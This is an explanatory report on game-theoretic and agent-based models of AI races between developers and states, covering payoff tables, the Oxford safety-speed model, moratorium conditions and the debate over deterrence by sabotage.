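# Game-theoretic and agent-based models as decision tools for AI governance

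## What a strategic model of AI competition contains

Game-theoretic and agent-based models formally describe situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. In AI governance, the study and practice of steering the development and use of artificial intelligence, researchers apply them to competition between the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and between the states that want to lead in the technology. Much of this work concerns race models, in which developers or states gain from reaching an AI capability first and may accept more danger to do so. Researchers usually draw advice from the results, for instance on whether a government should regulate, or whether two rivals could keep an agreement to slow down.

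### Players, choices, timing and payoffs

A modeller has to decide who the players are and what each can do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, has two countries as players. Each picks either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risk. Companies are not players, because the report assumes that governments guide them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the players are AI laboratories, three in the main case, and each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research on more capable systems. Safety effort is fixed, so a laboratory can respond to danger only by slowing down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the players are two firms, and each can choose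 any speed from a standstill to a maximum.

The modeller also decides when the players move and what they know when they do. In the basic RAND game, both countries choose once, at the same time, without knowing the other's choice, and both hold the same view of the benefits and risks. Gan's laboratories each choose one research share and keep it throughout. Players in these two models cannot change course when a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, because each sees both firms' capabilities at every date and may adjust its speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh also analyse a variant in which a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before release. Restraint is then harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

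Some rule has to connect choices to results, and chance usually enters here. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game between a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose a moratorium or a race, gives the frontrunner's probability of winning when both pause as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the frontrunner's lead and σ the degree of technological uncertainty. With no lead the probability is 50 percent. A lead equal to σ raises it to about 73 percent, and a lead three times as large to about 95 percent. The greater the uncertainty, the less a given lead is worth. A player who races against a pausing rival shifts these odds in its own favour and gives up some safety in exchange.

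A strategic model also contains payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player. In the RAND game, the country that arrives first receives A, the other receives B, and both lose an amount c if either of them accelerated. Gan assumes that a catastrophe destroys every laboratory's stake, but does not count harm to anyone else. The pace that Gan calls coordinated is therefore best for the laboratories jointly, but may not be best for society. Fudenberg and Koh likewise count only the firms' lost profits, and they point out that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to hold back. A result that racing is rational holds for players with the stated payoffs, which a particular company or government may not have.

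### Solving a game

The last part of the model is a way to predict behaviour from this description. Game theorists use an equilibrium concept, most often the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The table below shows a game between two AI developers, A and B, with invented payoffs. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

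| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. The same holds for B, so both race and each gets 2. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, although both developers would prefer the outcome in which both hold back and each gets 3.

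This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone (4 in the table), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (2) and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone (1). Each player can therefore decide to defect without knowing the other's payoffs or trusting the other's reasoning.

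Changing a single payoff can produce a different game. Suppose that racing alone brings less, so that each 4 in the table becomes a 2. A developer whose rival holds back now prefers to hold back as well (3 against 2), while a developer whose rival races still prefers to race (2 against 1). There are now two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. This is a coordination game, meaning a game with two or more equilibria in which each player wants to match what the other does. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back has no effect unless something, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs. In the coordination game, it may be enough for each side to see that the other is keeping its word. Abraham and colleagues obtain both games from one model, depending on the numbers.

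The numbers in the simple table only rank the outcomes, so replacing 4 with 100 would not change the analysis. Once chance is involved, the sizes of the numbers matter too, because a player weighs each outcome by its probability. If racing carries a one-in-ten risk of disaster, the modeller has to specify how much worse disaster is than coming second. Most race models include such a risk and so need magnitudes that nobody has measured.

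Games that unfold over time need a stricter test than the table does. Fudenberg and Koh require that each firm's plan remain its best one from every position the race could reach, including positions it would never reach if both firms followed their plans. This rules out empty threats, in which a firm tries to deter its rival by announcing a response it would not want to carry out.

### Running a simulation

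An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents follow rules and the overall result emerges from their interaction. The modeller writes a behavioural rule for each type of agent, such as "copy the most profitable competitor" or "release the product once its failure rate in tests falls below a set level". These rules take the place of an equilibrium concept. The computer applies them and updates the situation step by step, often over many runs with different random draws. Researchers can also simulate evolutionary games this way. In these games, agents copy more successful strategies, which then spread through the population.

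*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) lists what a simulation of AI regulation would need: different types of agents with their own decision rules, an environment of market conditions and existing law, proposed policies expressed as changes to costs or constraints, and measures of the outcome. Those measures should cover both the harm the policy aims to reduce and side effects such as market concentration and "compliance theatre". *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) describes a similar simulation of the market for large language models. Firms decide, among other things, how exclusive to make their models. Users choose between models based on technology, price, safety and the number of other users, and a government sets the market's rules.

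A solved game gives a condition that covers every value of its parameters (the numbers a modeller sets, such as the size of the prize or the chance of disaster). The RAND game, for example, is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the reward for accelerating alone exceeds c. A simulation gives results only for the values the modeller ran, so a claim about other values needs more runs. But a simulation can include dozens of different agents who learn, imitate and make mistakes, which is usually too complicated to solve on paper. *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels*, a paper on conservation policy, warns that small changes to the starting conditions or rules of agent-based models can have large effects later, and concludes that these models are often better suited to exploring possible mechanisms than to predicting what people will do.

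The two methods overlap in practice. Gan proves general results about racing laboratories and then computes a numerical case, and the firms in *Beyond Private or Public* optimise much as players in a game do.

### Explaining, comparing and forecasting

Researchers use these models to explain an incentive, compare policies or forecast. *Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model's purpose determines how one should build, check and interpret it. A model that serves one purpose needs a new justification before anyone relies on it for another, even if the code stays the same.

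A model explains an incentive by showing how a pattern could arise from what the parties want. The four-cell table above, for example, shows how two developers can end up in a race that both dislike, although neither is reckless or misinformed. This explanation holds only if the payoffs are ranked correctly, but their sizes don't need to be measured.

To compare policies, the modeller runs or solves the same model under several rules and ranks the results. *Beyond Private or Public* compares an unregulated market with subsidies for open-source models, a tax on harmful side effects, a cap on market share and a package of measures. Its numbers come from what it calls a "stylized calibration". The 35 percent cap, for instance, follows a threshold that several jurisdictions commonly use for market dominance. The paper treats the ranking of the policies as reliable even though its welfare score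 is a composite index with no natural unit. That is plausible where an error affects all the policies alike, but much less so where the ranking depends on how the index weighs innovation against harm, since a different weighting could put another policy on top.

People sometimes mistake a model's comparison for a forecast of what will happen or how likely it is. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and 69 months under a common rule on research. Comparing the two figures shows that, under the model's assumptions, competition speeds up development a great deal. Gan does not claim that real laboratories under such a rule would need nearly six years, since the paper's numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025),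 which urges regulators to make more use of simulation, also values it for revealing unintended consequences before a rule takes effect, rather than for prediction.

### Why there are few data

This modesty is hard to avoid in race models. The outcome of greatest concern, a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, has not happened, so there is no record of how often it follows from a given speed of development. Waiting for such a record would not help, because in many of these models the event ends the game. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks) as a one-time event.

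Frontier developers are few as well. Gan's main case has three companies, a number taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 18 months and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed come from the same example, and both are judgments. With so few firms, a statistician has almost nothing to compare, and each firm keeps part of what it knows private. Data do exist on some inputs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, cites figures from the research institute Epoch AI on what AI companies spend and who uses the chips. These figures help estimate what a race costs, but not how dangerous it is.

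### From arms races to AI races

The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had a pair of colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the players did not settle on constant defection, and Flood and Dresher thought this was evidence against the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash replied in writing that behaviour over a hundred linked rounds does not show what would be rational in a single one. Albert Tucker made up the story of the two prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

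Scholars of international politics used such games to explain arms races. The main works are Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on the prisoner's dilemma in international politics, Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), and "Arms Races and Cooperation" (1985) by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson. Economists meanwhile built models of firms racing for a patent. Glenn Loury published one in 1979, followed in 1980 by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz. Later models by Jennifer Reinganum (1982), Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), and Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985 and 1987) let firms vary their effort over time or respond to each other's progress. A firm that loses a patent race loses its investment, but these models don't include a disaster that harms both winner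 and loser.

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced that danger with a model in which teams skimp on safety to build the first powerful AI. A journal published it in 2016. "To Regulate or Not", an evolutionary study of an idealised AI race, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager wrote about computing prices and safety in 2023, and the RAND report was published in 2025.

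In 2026 the subject moved closer to mainstream economics. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* appeared in May, and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published a model of how industry resources shift from safety to speed. Fudenberg returned to the theme with Koh in September, more than forty years after his work on patent races. Days earlier, the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. Gan's paper applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September.

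## Payoff tables for two competing countries

RAND's game between two countries is the simplest of the recent race models, and its payoffs fit into a table with four cells. As before, A is the payoff for arriving first, B is the payoff for arriving second, and c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), so B is the value of adopting the rival's technology. The cost c represents misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half.

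### When accelerating pays

Suppose that the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), is the extra chance of arriving first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival only if g is larger than c.

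Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country then bears c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by exactly g. As long as first place is worth more than second, g is positive, and the country's best response is to accelerate too.

Take A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. Then g = 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table below shows the expected payoffs for two values of c.

| | c = 10 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
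| Only one accelerates | 72 for the accelerator, 48 for the other | 67 for the accelerator, 43 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 55 each |

With c = 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is cautious (72 against 70) or accelerates (60 against 48). With c = 15, it is a coordination game in which a country does better by holding back if its rival is cautious (70 against 67) and by accelerating if its rival accelerates (55 against 43).

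Cooperation can still be hard to reach in the coordination game, because a country that holds back alone does very badly. A country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than g/c, which is 80 percent when c = 15 but would be 20 percent if c were 60. Abraham and colleagues therefore advise the United States and China to build a shared understanding of the risks and ways to verify each other's conduct. The formula for g suggests two other ways to encourage cooperation. Sharing the benefits of AGI would narrow the gap between A and B, and making haste less effective would raise x.

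### Playing more than once

Governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round. Repetition can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both defect in the last round, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

AGI changes the usual analysis because its arrival ends the game. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is p. Until it does, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress: H each if both hold back, L for a country that accelerates alone, and M each if both accelerate. When AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game.

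In one version, each country commits to a single strategy until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is then stable if

(1 − p)(g − c) < p(H − L).

The left side is the gain from accelerating if AGI arrives this round, and the right side is what the accelerator gives up if it doesn't. With c = 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, caution is stable if it earns at least 0.23 more per round than accelerating alone. But a country that moves faster may well earn more in the meantime, which would make L larger than H and cooperation harder than in the one-shot game. With c = 15, an interim bonus for accelerating of just over a third of a point per round is enough to make a country abandon caution.

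In another version, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. It sustains cooperation if

c + (p / (1 − p))(H − M) > (1 − p)g + p(L − M).

If the interim returns are all equal, this reduces to c > (1 − p)g. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round and g = 12, c only has to exceed 1.2, so even the prisoner's dilemma with c = 10 allows lasting cooperation. A defector has a head start for only one round, when AGI will probably not arrive, and then suffers the harm of an accelerated race when AGI does arrive.

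The result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that each country sees at once when the other has accelerated, which in practice would require inspections or good intelligence. The second is that acceleration affects who reaches AGI first but not when, since p stays the same whatever the countries do. If acceleration also brought AGI closer, a head start of one round would be worth more.

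### When a second racer adds to the danger

In the RAND game, a single accelerating country does all the damage, and a second one adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. They do not work out the consequences, so the extension here is this report's own. If the second country to accelerate causes a further loss d to each country, then each loses c + d when both accelerate. RAND's model is the case where d = 0.

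Accelerating still gains a country g − c against a cautious rival, but now gains it g − d against an accelerating one. Each amount can be positive or negative, which gives the four games below, all with g = 12.

| | d below 12 | d above 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **c below 12** | Prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate | Chicken: one accelerates and the other holds back |
| **c above 12** | Coordination game: both hold back or both accelerate | Caution is always best: both hold back |

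Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. With c = 10 and d = 15, a country that accelerates alone gets 72 and its cautious rival gets 48, but if both accelerate they get 45 each. Each country therefore wants to accelerate if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other accelerates. A country benefits from visibly committing to accelerate before its rival does, so that the rival has to give way. Openness about AI programmes, which builds trust in the coordination game, could help a country make that commitment visible. In the bottom right cell, no treaty is necessary, because each country prefers caution whatever the other does.

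Abraham and colleagues conclude that in all the games they analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. This follows from setting d at zero. They consider chicken generally unrealistic, and in their table it requires a negative c, which would mean that haste makes the world safer. If d is larger than g, however, chicken no longer requires a negative c. d is small if one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, because a second adds little risk, but it could be substantial if a close race makes both sides skip tests they would otherwise run. Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, but its form excludes two of the four games before any values are chosen.

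### A race that defeats itself

RAND's model also treats the size of the prize and the size of the danger as independent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two rise together. They write about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of an American crash programme to build it assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that these make the race itself extremely dangerous.

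They give three reasons. A rival that expects such a weapon has a motive to attack before the weapon is ready. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its maker if the maker lost control of it. And the few people in command of the system could overturn the democracy the project was meant to protect.

In RAND's notation, c grows with A − B. If c is a fixed share of that gap, the game becomes a coordination game once the share exceeds 0.5 − x, which is 20 percent in the worked example. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still suffice. Katzke and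 Futerman also expect verification to be feasible, because satellites can detect the construction of very large data centres, but they concede that it would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

Much of this depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism, the theory that states seek survival, not domination. Such a state is at least as secure under mutual restraint as it would be if it won, so even a modest risk is reason enough to hold back. A government that also wants supremacy will accept more risk. Suppose the fixed cost c in the worked example is replaced with a chance of disaster that leaves both countries at 40, the same payoff as coming second. Accelerating alone then has a higher expected payoff than mutual restraint until the chance of disaster reaches about 29 percent.

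A country's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, an outcome it considers equally bad. Their model predicts that the United States would go ahead. The case for restraint therefore requires an agreement that makes China less likely to build one, and a general warning about the danger would not be enough.

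### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts a threshold on the argument. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85. The 15 percent risk is an assumption, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

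C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))Q − 1,

where σ is the degree of technological uncertainty and Q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and two evenly matched states, the threshold is reached when losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below this ratio, both states race, in what the paper calls the world of "Preemption". Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in "Trust", a coordination game. Above 8.9, they are in "Safe Harmony", where each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

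A fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. With a lead of 0.3, the frontrunner prefers to pause even if its rival races, while the laggard races unless C is at least 3.9. In this model, an American lead would therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. The threshold for a mutual pause is lowest when the two states are level.

Two features of the model make a moratorium look better than it otherwise might. First, two states that pause still get superintelligence, since one of them wins with complete safety and the other receives 1 − W. The pause therefore removes all the risk without delaying or forgoing any of the benefits. A permanent ban, or a pause of several decades, would need a higher C. Second, the model has only one round, so neither state can break the agreement later.

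The paper argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters and opinion polls since 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at that year's Bletchley Park summit, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These show concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning. Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), is evidence on the other side. The same paper adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which matters a great deal in a coordination game. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for a general audience by the researchers at KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, itself leaves open whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold.

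### Sabotage as a third move

A country might also respond to a rival's acceleration by sabotaging the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this to any project that threatens to give one of them lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could verify the other's compliance.

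Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or causing chips to fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make this ladder known in advance, put data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

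In the earlier example with c = 10, accelerating alone gave 72 and mutual caution gave 70. Suppose the rival stays cautious but sabotages any accelerated project, destroying it with probability k, and that a country whose project is destroyed gets 60. Accelerating then yields 72 − 12k on average, which is worse than caution once k exceeds 1/6.

If the stakes were larger and accelerating alone gave 172, sabotage would have to succeed 91 percent of the time to deter a country. If a ruined project put its owner back at 70, no success rate would deter anyone, because a failed attempt would leave the owner no worse off. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have criticised the proposal on similar grounds, arguing that a state that gives up its programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged.

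Deterrence also requires that the rival notice the project in time and be willing to attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the proposal weak on all three requirements: detectable progress, effective sabotage and a credible threat.

Abecassis is mainly concerned about detection. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line that would trigger sabotage. Abecassis replies that the step from there to a decisive advantage might be too short for anyone to react, and that developers will approach the line gradually, with no single moment that justifies an attack. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, so a foreign government would struggle to tell a commercial product from a dangerous project. This is also a problem for Katzke and Futerman, who expect superintelligence projects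 to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI work. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed development but did not stop it. He stresses that this is a small sample. If delay is not enough to deter, the attacker has to threaten something beyond the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely. Abecassis would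 therefore draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave room to act, though they don't say which projections they mean. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid this way. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because an attack on a power grid is obvious once it has happened, whereas the dispute over AI is about whether anyone would notice the forbidden act.

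Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because the threat of it forces a rival to spend money on protection, pushes it towards less risky methods and reveals its intentions if it continues anyway. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which told states to assume that rivals would disable their projects before completion. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that earlier red lines may be necessary, which brings them closer to Abecassis. But they expect the threat of sabotage to produce the inspections that such lines require, while he thinks the inspections would have to come first.

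The remaining requirement is the will to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think a government might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and that this would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. By then, according to Abecassis, it might be too late for sabotage to work.

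## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

A country in RAND's game can only accelerate or hold back, but a company that builds AI can also decide how long to test a system before release or how many researchers to assign to safety. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Some race models therefore let a developer give up safety by degrees for a better chance of winning. Much of the work on the resulting underinvestment in safety, which Gan calls a familiar mechanism, goes back to one short model from Oxford.

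### The Oxford model

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

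µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions. Doing so rarely lets a weak team overtake a strong one if µ is 10, but nearly always does if µ is 0.1.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

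A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. In equilibrium these two effects balance, and the point where they balance depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting εes/µ equal to ε/n gives

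s = µ / (en),

with a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A weak team has little to lose by cutting precautions, because it would seldom win with them. The same balancing of gain and loss gives

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1),

again with a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful. The most capable team wins, and the overall risk is the average of 1 − s across all the possible winners.

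If every team knows every capability, only the lead ∆ of the best team over the second matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as es is no larger than ∆, and the leader can afford a safety level of

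s = ∆ / e,

up to 1. The closer the second team, the more precautions the leader drops.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The table below gives the risk of disaster with two teams.

| What the teams know | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

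When µ and e are both 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5. If each team knows its own capability, the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5, but every other team chooses less. Weak teams take more risk to try to win, and stronger teams give up some safety to stay ahead of them. The winner's capability averages 2/3, which makes its average safety 1/3. If the teams know each other's capabilities too, the winner's safety equals its lead, which also averages 1/3.

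With e = 0.5, teams mind losing less. Teams that know nothing about capabilities now take full precautions, but with private knowledge the risk falls only to 56 percent. The risk is lower with public knowledge, at 42 percent, because teams can tell when a race is already decided. In a quarter of races, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and can take full precautions. A leader that knows only its own capability has to allow for the possibility of a close rival even when there is none.

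With µ = 2, private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from weak teams winning. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as µ grows. Public knowledge is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, even if both are highly capable. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with private knowledge and 9.7 percent with public knowledge.

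Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They also suggest steering research towards methods where skimping on safety gains little, and encouraging teams to merge. In the model, fewer teams are always safer if capabilities are public or unknown to all. But if each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

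The case in the top row of the table is hard to achieve in practice. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by arguing that organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test results for their new systems, so they know a good deal about their own position and their rivals'.

### Adding luck

In the Oxford model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states also choose how much performance to give up for safety, but a lead in performance only makes winning more likely. The probability of winning follows the same curve as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with m in place of 1/σ. Emery-Xu and colleagues call m the decisiveness of the race, and a high m means little uncertainty. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time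 if m = 5 and 88 percent if m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the Oxford one.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At low decisiveness, luck plays a large part and two evenly matched states gain little by cutting safety, so openness does much less harm in close races. Weak states still learn from openness that they are far behind and have little reason to gamble. Learning one's own capability, however, never makes the race safer in this model.

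Openness can add little risk even in a decisive race. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the Oxford formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent under both private and public knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is useful early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end. But nobody can directly measure m, which reflects how certain progress is, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how certain scientists and officials sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests that m was low. A government would have to judge, during the race, when m had risen enough to switch from disclosure to secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may lead states to overestimate m and cut safety unnecessarily.

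The theory's Cold War examples include the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, against 40 of its own. The initial rush fits the idea that a state will take risks when it thinks it is behind. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how carefully either side built them.

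Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them and the risk rises, regardless of what the states know about each other. This version seems closer to an industry in which several companies train and release powerful systems, and it suggests that the original Oxford figures may be too low.

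### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Teams in the Oxford model receive their capabilities by chance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the probability of "doom" but delays arrival.

The main result is that fragmentation, which means dividing the same total resources among more firms, shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. A firm that speeds up gains partly by taking some of its rivals' chance of winning, an incentive that a monopolist lacks. With more firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does.

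When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe win is worth 100 to the winner and doom is worth −400 to every firm. If AGI has a 25 percent chance of causing doom, winning is worth 75 − 100 = −25 on average, so a monopolist would rather not build it. With five equal firms, each expects 75/5 − 100 = −85 from racing. But a firm that leaves while the others carry on at the same risk expects −100, so it stays in. In this example, the value of winning turns negative when the chance of doom passes 20 percent, and adding more firms can push the chance past that point.

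The result depends on doom hurting a firm that stayed out as much as one that took part. As Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), firms therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." If the firm responsible for doom in the example lost an additional amount of more than 300, it would prefer to leave. But a fine might mean nothing after a real catastrophe, so a government would have to impose such a cost in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

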